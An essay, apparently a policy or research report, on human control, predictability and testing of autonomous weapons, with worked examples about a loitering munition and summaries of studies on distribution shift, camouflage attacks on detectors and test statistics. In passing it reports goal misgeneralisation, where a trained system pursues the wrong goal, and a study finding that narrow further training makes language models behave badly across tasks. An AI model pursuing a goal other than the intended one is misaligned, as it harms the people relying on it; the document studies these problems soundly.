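Boulanin and colleagues expect most situations to need all three kinds of measure, in a combination that depends on the weapon, the surroundings and the user. If the enemy can jam the radio link, for example, the army can't rely on supervision and has to restrict the types of target or add fail-safes. Weapons aimed at people would probably always need human supervision or direct human control, because a person's legal status can change from one moment to the next.

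The study also sets an overall test for human control. The user must have reasonable certainty about the weapon's effects in the specific environment, and must exercise judgement and intent in the specific attack. The first requirement is for predictability, while the second requires somebody to make a decision and to be able to influence how the weapon functions. Predictability is therefore part of human control under this test, but is not enough on its own.

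They also say that an effective user must be able to predict a weapon's behaviour and effects. This seems right. A commander who sets a boundary relies on a forecast of what the munition will do inside it, and if she has no grounds for that forecast, the boundary may achieve very little. Suppose a contractor replaces the munition's software overnight without telling her, and the new version attacks trucks as well as tanks. Her authority, procedures and map haven't changed, and she still chooses where and when the munition flies, but she has unknowingly lost control over what it attacks.

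### A smaller valley with the same software

The munition example shows that the work can't be neatly divided between developers who supply predictability and commanders who supply control. Suppose 40 civilian vehicles are in the 20-square-kilometre valley at launch and two more arrive each minute. Over 30 minutes, the munition's camera sees 100. If the error rate is again one in a thousand and errors are independent, the classifier has about a 9.5% chance of mistaking at least one of them for armour.

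The commander now cuts the area to five square kilometres, which contains only 10 of the 40 vehicles. The main road still runs through it, so two vehicles still arrive each minute. If she keeps the 30-minute limit, the camera sees 70 vehicles and the chance of a false match falls to 6.8%. If she also cuts the time to ten minutes, the camera sees 30 and the chance falls to 3.0%. She has removed more than two thirds of the risk without changing the software, but the munition is also less likely to find any tanks.

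In the ICRC's narrow sense, the munition is no more predictable than before, because its classifier works the same way and has the same error rate. In the broad sense, the commander has made the outcome much more predictable. Developers therefore determine narrow predictability largely on their own, but broad predictability also depends on the people who decide where and when to use the weapon. The rule of proportionality mainly concerns the broad sense.

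Supervision can also improve the broad forecast. Suppose the commander keeps the original area and time but has a video link and an operator who cancels 80% of mistaken dives, after which the munition resumes its search. The chance of a mistaken strike falls from 9.5% to about 2.0%, which is lower than with the smaller area and shorter time. But this forecast depends on the 80% figure, which I made up for the example and which a real army would have to establish by watching operators under pressure. The commander has replaced some uncertainty about the classifier with uncertainty about the operator. If the operator also panics and cancels correct dives, the attack's military result may become less predictable than without him.

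Predictability and control are still separate things. A commander exercises control when she sets limits on the weapon's use, and being able to predict its behavior better is a result. But an assessment of her control that ignores how those limits affect predictability leaves out most of the reason for setting them.

### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers have tried to define meaningful control more exactly. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) draws on a theory of free will by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argued that people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have ordinary causes, as long as they have a kind of rational control called *guidance control*. The paper extends this idea to actions that people carry out through machines, and proposes two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

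The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. For example, in a fatal crash in 2016, a car in autonomous mode mistook a large white truck for sky. The driver had every reason to brake for a truck, but the car didn't respond to its presence. The *tracing* condition requires the outcome to always be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and operation who adequately understands the system and the moral significance of using it.

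Neither condition mentions predictability, and a weapon can be predictable without meeting the tracking condition, or meet it without being fully predictable. If a bus full of refugees stops beside a tank, the commander has an excellent reason to call off the strike, but a munition that responds only to armoured vehicles will strike anyway. It fails the tracking condition, even though anyone who had read the manual could have predicted this. A much more sophisticated munition might hold back for many reasons that the commander would endorse, including some she hadn't thought of. She couldn't say in advance which tank it would strike, or whether it would strike at all, much as she can't predict everything a trusted lieutenant will do. She would still need good evidence that it responds to the right reasons, so she would need to predict the pattern of its decisions even if she couldn't predict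 each one.

How tracking applies is less clear when the commander closes the road before launch so that no bus can reach the tank. If "the system" means only the munition, it still fails the tracking test because it cannot recognize buses, but if it includes the commander, the roadblock and the timer, it does respond to her reasons, because she built them into the conditions of the attack. The wider reading better fits how armies already use simple weapons, but it depends heavily on the commander having foreseen the problem.

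The tracing condition depends more directly on predictability. If nobody in the chain could have foreseen that the munition might strike harvesters, nobody adequately understood what they were releasing. But the condition requires only one person with that understanding. If the developer knew of the danger to harvesters and left it out of the manual, the condition might hold even though the commander didn't know of it, because an investigator could trace the strike to the developer. Article 36 would say that control had failed, because the user lacked accurate information about the technology. Article 36's requirement is more useful for a commander who has to judge whether an attack is lawful, because she can't use information that the developer withholds.

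Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also explain why a human's presence alone is not enough. Someone "in the loop" may be unable to influence the most important parts of the process, may lack information or options, or may not understand what the system can do. They add that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A user gets some of that knowledge if the weapon is predictable, and an opportunity to intervene if it has an abort button. A court would have trouble holding her responsible for failing to stop a bad strike if it found that she had only one of these.

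### Is a weapon that nobody can recall under control?

These accounts differ most sharply over munitions without a radio link. The question is whether a person who foresees the effects well and sets tight limits has exercised enough control by the time she launches the weapon.

*What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini's 2019 report for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, describes five levels of human control, from highest to lowest. At the first, a person selects every target and starts every attack. At the second, software suggests targets and a person chooses among them. At the third, software selects a target and a person has to approve it. At the fourth, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself, but a supervisor can override it. At the fifth, the weapon selects and attacks targets with no human involvement after planning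 and activation. Amoroso and Tamburrini would make the first two levels the default, with internationally agreed exceptions. They might accept the fourth for weapons that defend places or vehicles with people in them, such as the American Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome. They regard the fifth as incompatible with meaningful human control.

Predictability does affect how much human control their scheme demands. They treat loitering, learned decision-making and swarming as features that may make a weapon less predictable, and so as strong reasons to demand a higher level of control. The munition in the valley has two of the three. But they don't permit any weapon to operate at the fifth level, however predictable it is.

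Boulanin and colleagues are less strict about weapons that attack objects. They think supervision might be unnecessary in some narrow circumstances, where limits on the weapon and its surroundings give the user enough certainty that no protected people or objects are at risk. The desert column is a plausible example. A year earlier, an ICRC report had called supervision, intervention and the ability to deactivate "absolute minimum requirements" for countering the risk of unpredictable consequences. Neil Davison prepared that report and co-wrote the later study, so even people who work closely together on the subject haven't always agreed on when supervision is necessary.

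Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar split among other scholars. Roorda holds that a military can preserve meaningful control by following NATO's existing targeting procedures, which include careful planning and choice of weapons. O'Connell and Asaro hold that a human operator must always take a "near-time decision" to start each attack. The weapon's predictability is crucial if Roorda is right, because control then depends almost entirely on the plan, but if O'Connell and Asaro are right, no degree of predictability can make up for a missing decision.

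Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argues for deciding in advance what a weapon may do, because some weapons act too fast for a person to follow and others are so slow and uneventful that nobody could stay alert. Her model is the advance care directive, in which people state what medical treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. In an *advance control directive*, responsible people would record what an autonomous system may do, after deliberating without time pressure. They would first work with the system in trials and simulations, slowing down fast engagements and speeding up slow ones so that they could follow the decisions. Command of this kind doesn't need constant direct control, but it relies on the weapon behaving as it did when its commanders wrote the directive. Devitt acknowledges that it is an open question whether autonomous systems can be predictable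 enough.

The ceasefire example is a problem for any version of this approach. A patient's directive takes effect because the patient can no longer decide, whereas a commander can still change her mind after launch and may have good reasons to. How much this matters depends on how quickly the situation can change. The ICRC contrasts a ten-minute flight with two days of loitering. Over ten minutes, a well-informed commander could reasonably accept the small chance of wanting to recall the munition, as she already does with an artillery shell over a shorter time. Over two days, she almost certainly couldn't accept that risk, even if the classifier never made a mistake. A sensible rule would therefore require a recall link mainly when a weapon stays active long enough for its user's reasons to change, however good the forecasts are.

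### Planned harm and unpredictable soldiers

Some critics think this discussion gives predictability too much attention. Conroy (who earlier published as Devitt) concludes from her examples of planned harm to civilians that focusing on predictability is unlikely to reduce awful outcomes. But the people who planned those attacks were also, in her words, "in the loop", so her examples count equally against relying on human control.

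Predictability still prevents unintended harm. It also makes planned harm harder to excuse, since a commander who had a reliable forecast of civilian deaths can't later blame them on the weapon's unexpected behavior. Conroy's recommendations include test scenarios built around the law of armed conflict and better knowledge of the civilian environment. Both would improve forecasts, so she seems to disagree more about how much to emphasize predictability than about whether it is worth having.

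Another objection is that human soldiers are unpredictable too. They get tired, frightened and angry, and they misidentify targets. The ICRC accepts that no weapon is completely predictable, even under direct human control. If a munition made fewer and more foreseeable mistakes than an infantry platoon, it would seem odd to reject the munition as unpredictable.

If predictability is the only issue, the comparison with soldiers is hard to answer, and opponents of autonomous weapons would do better not to claim that soldiers are easy to predict. Their stronger reply is that a commander doesn't rely only on predicting what a soldier will do. The soldier has legal duties of his own, can notice that the situation has changed, can refuse an order, and can stand trial. A commander using a munition has none of these safeguards if her prediction is wrong, so she needs to be able to predict its behavior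 more accurately.

Munitions that share a classifier are also more likely than soldiers to make the same mistake at once. If 500 soldiers each have a small chance of mistaking a harvester for a tank, they will mostly err at different times and places, and a soldier nearby may notice. But 500 such munitions may all make that mistake on the first morning of the harvest. An average error rate would not reveal this risk, even if it were lower than the soldiers'. Because the munitions share software, however, engineers who find the fault can correct it in every munition that has not yet been launched.

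## What makes learning and adaptive systems hard to predict?

Engineers must find a fault shared by many munitions before they can correct it. When software learns from data, such a fault can stay hidden during trials for several reasons, most of which have little to do with chance.

### Randomness and ignorance

Statistics can describe randomness inside a weapon, but not its behaviour in conditions that nobody has observed. Once trials have measured the rate of a random failure, such as a fuse that fails in 2% of launches, headquarters can plan around it. If the army has never fired the weapon at white-painted tanks, headquarters has no failure rate for them.

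A classifier's overall error rate is the average of its error rates in each condition, weighted by the share of vehicles it classifies in that condition. If it errs on 0.1% of vehicles in summer and 30% in snow, and a tenth of the vehicles it classifies are in snow, the overall rate is about 3.1%. A million more summer trials would measure the summer error rate more precisely but provide no information about the error rate in snow.

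Winter trials and weather records would fill that gap, but only if somebody suspects that snow matters. The sum leaves out any condition that nobody has thought of. Enemy decisions are even harder to predict, because an enemy can change tactics in response to the weapon, so past frequencies may not hold.

A munition's behaviour can be hard to predict even when its classifier has no randomness. A frozen classifier is normally *deterministic*, which means that the same image always produces the same score. But the munition almost never captures exactly the same image twice, and the commander doesn't know at launch which images it will capture. She could work out its behaviour in advance only by running the classifier on those images.

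### Training data that fit more than one rule

Many different rules usually fit a set of training data about equally well, and the data don't determine which one the system will learn. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) gives the example of a mouse searching a maze for cheese. If the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner during training, "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" earn almost the same reward. A mouse that has learned to go to the corner seems well trained until the cheese is somewhere else, and then it still navigates skillfully to the corner.

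They prove that training can go wrong in this way whenever situations that reveal the difference between the two goals are rare enough. Let α be the share of training situations in which the goals call for different behaviour, and let ε be the shortfall from the best possible score that the developers will accept. If scores run from 0 to 1, a system that always pursues the wrong goal loses at most α on average, so it can pass if α is no larger than ε. In use, these situations may make up a much larger share, β. If the system loses more than *C* in each of them, its average score falls short of the best possible by more than β*C*.

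The proof concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, but similar arithmetic applies to the munition's classifier. Suppose that 5 of its 1,000 training images show tracked harvesters, and the rest show tanks or wheeled civilian vehicles. The rule "anything large on tracks is armour" gets 995 of the images right. Developers who are satisfied with 99% accuracy may well accept a classifier that follows this rule. But in a valley where half the tracked vehicles are harvesters, it would misclassify half the tracked vehicles. The proof shows that training can end this way, but not how often it does.

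Abdel Sadek and colleagues also test a remedy, which is to keep training the system on situations where it falls furthest short of the best possible result. For the mouse, this means moving the cheese away from the corner until the mouse follows it. In their simulated mazes, systems trained this way pursued the wrong goal less often, though some still did. Developers must be able to create the situations that expose the wrong goal and score them correctly. For the munition, they would have to include harvesters in the simulator.

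*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training process *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on new data from the same source. One of its experiments compared 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed used for training. Their accuracy on the standard test averaged 75.9%, with a spread of 0.1 points. On pixelated versions of the images, it averaged 19.7%, with a spread of 2.4 points. The wider spread suggests that the classifiers had learned somewhat different rules, even though their standard test scores were nearly the same. A developer who retrains the munition's classifier on the same images with a new seed may therefore deliver a weapon that has the same test score but behaves differently.

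### New places

Models that agree on familiar images can disagree on unfamiliar ones. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. *SULAND_v2* (Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues, 2026) measured its effect on 35 object detectors trained on low-altitude images from Italy to find two types of landmine lying on the ground. All 35 did worse on images from the United States. The table shows four of them. The score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses mines or raises false alarms. Precision is the share of its detections that were correct.

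| Detector | Score, Italy | Score, US | Precision, Italy | Precision, US |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLOv12-Small | 0.908 | 0.470 | 92% | 46% |
| RF-DETR-Large | 0.880 | 0.799 | 93% | 88% |
| YOLO26-Nano | 0.874 | 0.235 | 91% | 50% |
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-101) | 0.865 | 0.746 | 90% | 86% |

A buyer who saw only the Italian scores would choose YOLOv12-Small, but more than half of its detections in the US were false. RF-DETR-Large and YOLO26-Nano scored almost the same in Italy, but in the US RF-DETR-Large found 68% of the mines and YOLO26-Nano found 19%. The study is about humanitarian demining, where a missed mine is usually the worst error. For an autonomous weapon, the fall in precision would be more worrying, because a false detection could lead to a strike.

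The results don't show why some detectors performed better, because the detectors differed in both design and earlier training. The American images also differed from the Italian ones in camera angle, distance and the appearance of the mines, as well as in terrain. Some of the apparent failure in an earlier version of the data occurred because the labels for the two mine types had been swapped in the American images. Correcting them raised the average score of one family of detectors by about 25 percentage points. Testers should therefore check their labels before concluding that a system is unpredictable, since labelling errors can look like system failures.

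Detectors that look for vehicles from the air have similar problems. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) lists road networks, vehicle types, lighting and camera angle among the differences that make them less accurate. The researchers generated artificial aerial images to help detectors adapt from the original region to a new one. This improved a standard detection score by 4–23% compared with training only on data from the original region. Developers can therefore avoid some of the loss in accuracy, but they have to know where the detector will be used.

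Smoke and dust can also hide parts of a vehicle that a classifier relies on. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) examines this problem for CLIP, a general-purpose model trained on images with captions. It cites earlier studies in which CLIP handled some kinds of distribution shift better than conventional classifiers but still performed much worse when researchers altered the images in targeted ways. Broader training seems to reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

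A weapon may perform poorly even in conditions that its training data included. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical weapon that learns from images of many climates, including the tropics, but is field-tested only in temperate Europe. Its engineers keep adjusting it until it does well in those tests, and the adjustments may make it worse in the tropics. This is a plausible argument rather than a measured result, but it suggests that a list of the places in a weapon's training data is a poor guide to where it will work.

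### Camouflage and deliberate deception

In war, an enemy can create a distribution shift on purpose, for example by camouflaging its vehicles. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle, all without camouflage, and tested it on seven of those types. On new photographs without camouflage, it scored 86.6 out of 100 on a measure of how accurately it named vehicles and drew boxes around them. On real photographs of camouflaged vehicles, its score fell to 56.8. It scored 54.1 on vehicles camouflaged with foliage, 60.4 on those with netting, and 75.4 on those with multi-spectral camouflage, which changes a vehicle's surface more than its outline.

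Most of the photographs were close-ups taken from the ground, and the vehicles were generally easy to see. The main difficulty was telling similar vehicles apart, so the results don't show that the detector would mistake a tractor for a tank. But confusing a Russian T-90 with a German Leopard 2, both of which were in the test, could be fatal for the Leopard's crew. A munition several hundred metres overhead would also have a much poorer view than these photographs gave the detector.

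Stein and colleagues recovered almost half of the loss by using image-editing software to add artificial camouflage to some of the training photographs. The score on camouflaged vehicles rose to 69.9, and the detector did no worse on vehicles without camouflage. Even drawing crude black bars across the photographs raised the score to 62.6. But the best editing method didn't help with multi-spectral camouflage, probably because the software had been trained on few examples of it. Developers can prepare a detector for camouflage they expect and can imitate, but an enemy has a strong incentive to use other kinds.

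An attacker can design a camouflage pattern to fool a particular kind of detection software. One way is to keep adjusting the pattern, checking how each change affects the detector's score, until the detector misses the vehicle. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) describes patterns designed for a general type of scene. The patterns still worked when the researchers pasted the painted vehicles into five new backgrounds of the same type, with changes in weather and season. Pasted images are an easier test than a muddy vehicle on a real road, but the result suggests that an attacker doesn't need a new pattern for every location.

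Deliberate deception makes an average error rate much less informative. An error rate of one in a thousand for a munition's classifier is an average over the vehicles used in its trials. An enemy who has captured a munition can search for a pattern that causes the error and paint it on every tank. This mainly protects the tanks, but civilians would be in more danger if an enemy found a way to make the classifier identify ordinary trucks as armour, perhaps to waste munitions or to discredit the attacker.

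### Small errors that grow

When a system steers, each of its actions changes what its camera sees next, whereas a classifier's mistake about one truck doesn't change how the next truck looks. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) explains how this affects robots that learn by imitating an expert. The training data show only situations the expert got into, so a small mistake can take the robot somewhere the expert never went. There it has no good example to follow and is more likely to make another mistake. One standard remedy is to let the robot make mistakes, ask the expert what it should have done at each point, and add the answers to the training data.

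Even without this feedback, small risks add up. If a drone has a 0.1% chance of deviating from its intended behaviour at each decision, independently of the others, the chance of at least one deviation in 1,000 decisions is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. At ten decisions a second, the drone would make 1,000 decisions in 100 seconds.

The steps are unlikely to be independent, though, because deviations may have a common cause, such as fog. Suppose fog affects 1% of flights and gives the drone a 10% chance of deviating at each step, while in clear air it never deviates. The average risk per step is still 0.1%, but the chance of at least one deviation is now about 1% instead of 63%. The flights that go wrong have about 100 deviations each.

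Deviations may also cause further deviations. Suppose the risk is 0.1% per step until the drone first deviates and 10% per step after that. The chance of at least one deviation is still 63%, but the average number of deviations per flight is about 37 instead of 1. A tester who knew only the average risk per step couldn't tell whether to expect frequent small lapses or rare disasters.

A controller trained to copy an expert can make growing errors even when the machine it controls is *stable*, meaning that the effect of a small push dies away by itself. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that for some stable machines, any imitator that responds smoothly and without randomness will stray from the expert's path. Relative to the imitator's error on the expert's own data, this deviation grows exponentially with the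 number of steps. This happens because the expert's demonstrations fit two possible machines, and the corrections that steady one would destabilise the other. In a simulation of a deliberately difficult machine, the learned controllers ended up doing worse than random commands or no commands at all.

The main proof does not depend on randomness. Even if the machine, the expert and the imitator are all deterministic, the outcome can be practically impossible to forecast. For example, if an error grows by 5% at each step, two drones that start one centimetre apart will be 1.3 metres apart after 100 steps and about 170 metres apart after 200. To forecast a drone's position to within a metre at step 200, a commander would have to know its starting position to within about 0.06 millimetres.

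Simchowitz and colleagues also show how to avoid this growth in some cases, for example by having the system commit to several actions at a time or giving it demonstrations from a wider range of situations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) notes that errors tend to accumulate less severely when a system picks from a fixed set of actions than when it controls something continuous. Flying a drone requires continuous control, so it is the harder case. But the proof concerns the worst case, and many real drones fly well.

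### Weapons that react to one another

Autonomous systems that are predictable on their own may not be predictable together. Suppose ten munitions circle over the same valley and share their detections. Each one dives if its classifier gives an object a score above 0.9, but to make use of the shared reports, the threshold drops to 0.7 if another munition has reported armour at that spot. A harvester drives past. Nine munitions score it at 0.75, and the tenth, which has an awkward view, scores it at 0.91. The tenth munition's report lowers the threshold for the other nine, so all ten attack the harvester, when only one would have done so without the shared reports.

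Every rule in this example is simple, and an engineer could inspect it. The failure comes from the munitions acting together, so testing them one at a time would not reveal it. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since ten types of system can form 1,013 groups of two or more. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list drone swarms deployed without adequate testing among the dangers of military AI, but they don't measure how much harder a swarm is to predict than its members.

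An army can test its own systems together, but it can't test them with the enemy's. Simmons-Edler and colleagues imagine an autonomous border patrol that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. If the other side has a similar system, it may treat the return fire as an attack too. The exchange could escalate even if each system behaved as its own tests predicted. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a UNIDIR policy note by Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025), also warns of unintended escalation, particularly when AI speeds up decisions. Faster exchanges give people less time to realise that nobody meant to start a battle.

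### Frozen models, updates and learning in use

Freezing a model keeps its rule fixed, but the conditions in which it is used can still change. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, give the example of an army that changes its uniforms, so that a classifier no longer recognises its soldiers. The classifier is still deterministic, but its old test results are no longer a good guide to its performance.

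A model that kept learning might adapt to the new uniforms, which is the best argument for online learning. But its earlier test results would become less relevant as it changed, and it would also need feedback on its errors. A munition that has just hit a harvester it classified as a tank may get no such feedback, and if it trains on its own guess as the correct answer, it will become more confident in the mistake. If an army has 500 reusable drones that learn separately, it will eventually have 500 different models, and testing one will provide less evidence about the others. An enemy could also stage misleading scenes for them to learn from.

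Learning during use also complicates investigations. After a bad strike by a system whose model is fixed, investigators can rerun the model on the recorded images if the recordings survive. If the system was still learning, they also need a copy of the model as it was at the time of the strike. Persi Paoli and colleagues warn that the opacity and adaptiveness of AI systems can make it harder to investigate alleged violations of the law of armed conflict.

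Many developers freeze the model, retrain it at the factory when they have new data, and freeze it again. This gives testers a fixed version to examine, but retraining doesn't necessarily erase what the model learned before. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained software agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a small maze, then trained most of them again with a different object. They then placed each agent in mazes containing two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

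An agent's preferences from the first round of training persisted after the second, even for colours and shapes that weren't part of the new goal. Reversing the order of the two rounds could also change its preferences significantly. If a weapon behaved similarly, a munition retrained to attack wheeled carriers might keep some of its old tendency to attack anything on tracks, and testing it only on wheeled carriers would not reveal this.

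The same experiments give some reason for optimism, because the agents' preferences were fairly consistent and Brown and Young could predict them quite well from the agents' training history. A model fitted only to agents with one round of training could even predict the preferences of agents with two. These were simple agents in toy mazes, and their models stayed fixed during the tests, so the results are limited evidence about online learning. But they do suggest that a military should ask its suppliers for the full training history of a weapon's software, including earlier versions.

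Retraining can have even wider effects in general-purpose language models, which developers increasingly connect to software tools so that they can act as *agents*. In a civilian study published in *Nature* in January 2026 and cited by Brown and Young, Betley and colleagues found that further training on a narrow task can make a language model behave badly across a much broader range of tasks. Militaries have begun to try out such models for planning, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues list the American Defense Llama and the Chinese ChatBIT among the systems that developers have demonstrated. A munition can dive on something or disarm itself, but a language-model agent with access to messages, maps and code can do far more, so it is much harder to list the possible outcomes before anyone uses it.

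## How much can testing establish about future behaviour?

A test shows what a weapon did on particular occasions. To predict its behaviour from test results, testers need a reason to think that future occasions will be similar. Engineers often set out this reasoning in an *assurance case*, which *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase et al., 2026) divides into a claim, evidence and an argument. For the loitering munition, the claim might be that fewer than 1% of launches end in a strike on a civilian vehicle. The evidence would be its trial record, and the argument would be the reasons for thinking that trials on a test range support a claim about a valley in wartime.

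Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that, for AI agents in military command, the weakest step is the argument from test results to future behaviour. A developer can run every required test and still have little basis for predicting how such a system will behave in the field. The review excludes conventional machine learning, such as the munition's classifier, but this argument is the hardest part there too.

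### Counting clean trials

Suppose each launch has the same probability *p* of ending in a mistaken strike, and the launches are independent. The chance that *n* launches all go well is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. A long run of clean launches would be very unlikely if *p* were high, so testers who see one can rule out high values of *p*. By convention, they usually rule out any value that would have given the clean run a chance of 5% or less. The borderline value satisfies (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, and taking logarithms gives

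*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

To support a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence, testers need 299 trials without a failure. To support one below 0.1%, they need 2,995. The number of trials needed is approximately 3/*p*, where *p* is the failure rate.

If a munition completes 299 trials without a failure, testers can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1%. This means that a munition with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass the test at most 5% of the time, not that the failure rate has a 95% chance of being below 1%. A munition with a true failure rate of 0.5% meets the standard but has only a 22% chance of passing. Testers can decide in advance to allow one failure, but then they need 473 trials to support the same claim.

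Trials of an autonomous weapon have to differ enough from one another. If a crew flies a munition past the same harvester hundreds of times in one afternoon, the results show little about how it will respond to other vehicles or conditions. Someone also has to determine whether each result was correct, which can take longer than the trial itself.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper, Butler and Finelli showed how quickly testing becomes impractical as the reliability standard rises. If software has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, a typical standard for flight controls, the expected wait for a single failure is about 1.14 million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

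Nobody is likely to hold a munition to that standard. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* concludes that only "relatively modest" reliability can be scientifically claimed for software. A failure rate of 1% or 0.1% is modest in this sense, but a claim of one in a million would need about three million trials without a failure.

A manufacturer could not avoid those trials by fitting two classifiers and letting the munition dive only when both identify the target as armour. The only way to measure how often both are wrong is to test them together. If each is wrong about one civilian vehicle in a thousand and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about one in a million. But Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of the same program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence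 would predict. Two classifiers trained on similar photographs could easily make the same mistakes too.

### A hundred and twenty kinds of mission

The 299 trials support a claim about conditions like those tested. Suppose the army wants to use the munition in four kinds of weather and three kinds of terrain, against five types of target, with or without enemy countermeasures such as camouflage. That makes 4 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 120 combinations. Testing each separately to the 1% level would take 120 × 299 = 35,880 clean trials.

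Even a very good munition would almost certainly fail this programme. If its true failure rate were 0.1% in every combination, a tenth of the permitted rate, it would still fail about 36 times in 35,880 trials. A munition with a failure rate of exactly 1% in every combination would pass about six of the 120 combinations by chance. To keep the chance of passing even one substandard combination below 5%, testers would need 775 trials without a failure for each combination, or 93,000 in all.

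The 120 combinations are also coarse. "Snow" covers a light dusting and a blizzard, and the list leaves out the time of day, the height of the munition and the other traffic. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) estimates that an autonomous system could easily face billions to trillions of combinations. Nobody can test them all, so testers have to assume that a system's performance in some conditions is evidence of how it will perform in others.

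### Fewer trials and stronger assumptions

| Plan | Clean trials | Main assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test all 120 combinations separately | 35,880 | Missions within a combination are alike |
| Test 20 combinations that include every pair of conditions | 5,980 | No failure needs three particular conditions at once |
| Draw trials at random from the expected missions | 299 | Future missions have the same mix, and only the average matters |

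The second plan is an example of *experimental design*, choosing trials so that each one provides as much information as possible. Twenty combinations are enough to test every pair of conditions, such as each kind of weather with each terrain, or each terrain with each target. But the plan can miss a failure that happens only when a particular vehicle stands in snow under a camouflage net. The risk for an untested combination could also exceed 1% if each of its six pairs adds a little risk.

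The third plan needs only 299 trials in total, but a munition could pass it despite failing every time in one combination of conditions. If all 120 combinations are equally common, such a munition's average failure rate is 0.83%, which meets the standard, and there is an 8% chance that 299 random trials never include the combination in which it fails. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that test data must be complete and representative of the environment where the system will operate. That requirement is reasonable for a delivery robot in a known city, but an army often doesn't know where it will fight next, and the enemy can influence the conditions.

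Testers can also use a statistical model to combine results from different conditions. In a simple model, each kind of weather, terrain, target and countermeasure multiplies the odds of failure by a fixed factor, whatever the other conditions. A trial in snowy fields therefore also provides information about snowy forests, and there are 11 unknowns to estimate instead of 120. Suppose the failure rate is 1% in good conditions, and that snow and camouflage netting each triple the odds. The model then predicts a failure rate of about 8% for a netted vehicle in snow. If snow settles on the net and hides the vehicle's outline completely, the true rate might be 50%. A model with interactions between every pair of conditions could represent this, but it has 46 unknowns and needs more data.

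When failures are rare, a model fitted to test results can learn little from them. It can learn more from the classifier's scores. If the munition attacks at a score of 0.9, a civilian vehicle that scores 0.89 is a warning even though it was not attacked. Testers can also use fewer munitions by flying the camera over real traffic on an ordinary aircraft and recording what the munition would have attacked.

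The Department of Defense recommends two further ways to reduce the number of trials. In *sequential testing*, testers use the results of each round to choose the next, so if scores in snow are worrying, they run more trials in snow. *Bayesian* methods combine new results with earlier knowledge. If testers treat what they know about a previous version as equivalent to 200 clean trials, they need only about 99 new ones to reach 299. This saving is justified only if the two versions behave alike; otherwise, testers credit the new version with performance it has not shown.

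These methods require statisticians, data and test ranges that a military may not have. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) credited the US Air Force with 75 years of rigorous testing. But the study found that the service lacked the processes and infrastructure to test AI nearly as rigorously as its other weapons, according to Federal News Network. The Pentagon has since published detailed guidance, but that alone doesn't supply the staff or test ranges.

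### A bomb that distinguishes tracks from wheels

Published test results for weapons that choose their own targets are scarce. The StormBreaker, or Small Diameter Bomb II, an American glide bomb with a radar and infrared seeker, is a useful comparison because its seeker classifies vehicles as wheeled or tracked. It isn't an autonomous weapon in the sense used here, since DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, describes it as guiding itself to a designated target cue.

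Before the bomb's main operational trial, DOT&E reported that it had succeeded in 19 of 22 flight tests in its normal attack mode, including classifying the target correctly. The observed failure rate was 14%, but with so few tests, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 35%. DOT&E separately counted how often the bombs worked properly in free flight, listing 40 successes and 13 failures among the 57 bombs used in tests up to then.

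The programme fixed the causes of the three failed flight tests, but nobody had flown the corrected bomb 22 times, so the record should not be treated as 22 out of 22. Butler and Finelli examine a more sophisticated way of accounting for fixes, in which engineers extrapolate from past fixes to estimate how reliable the latest version is. In one program they discuss, the failure rate fell from 98% per input after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. Progress then slows, because each remaining fault is rarer and takes longer to find. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the flight-control standard, and finding the last fault would take about 340,000 years.

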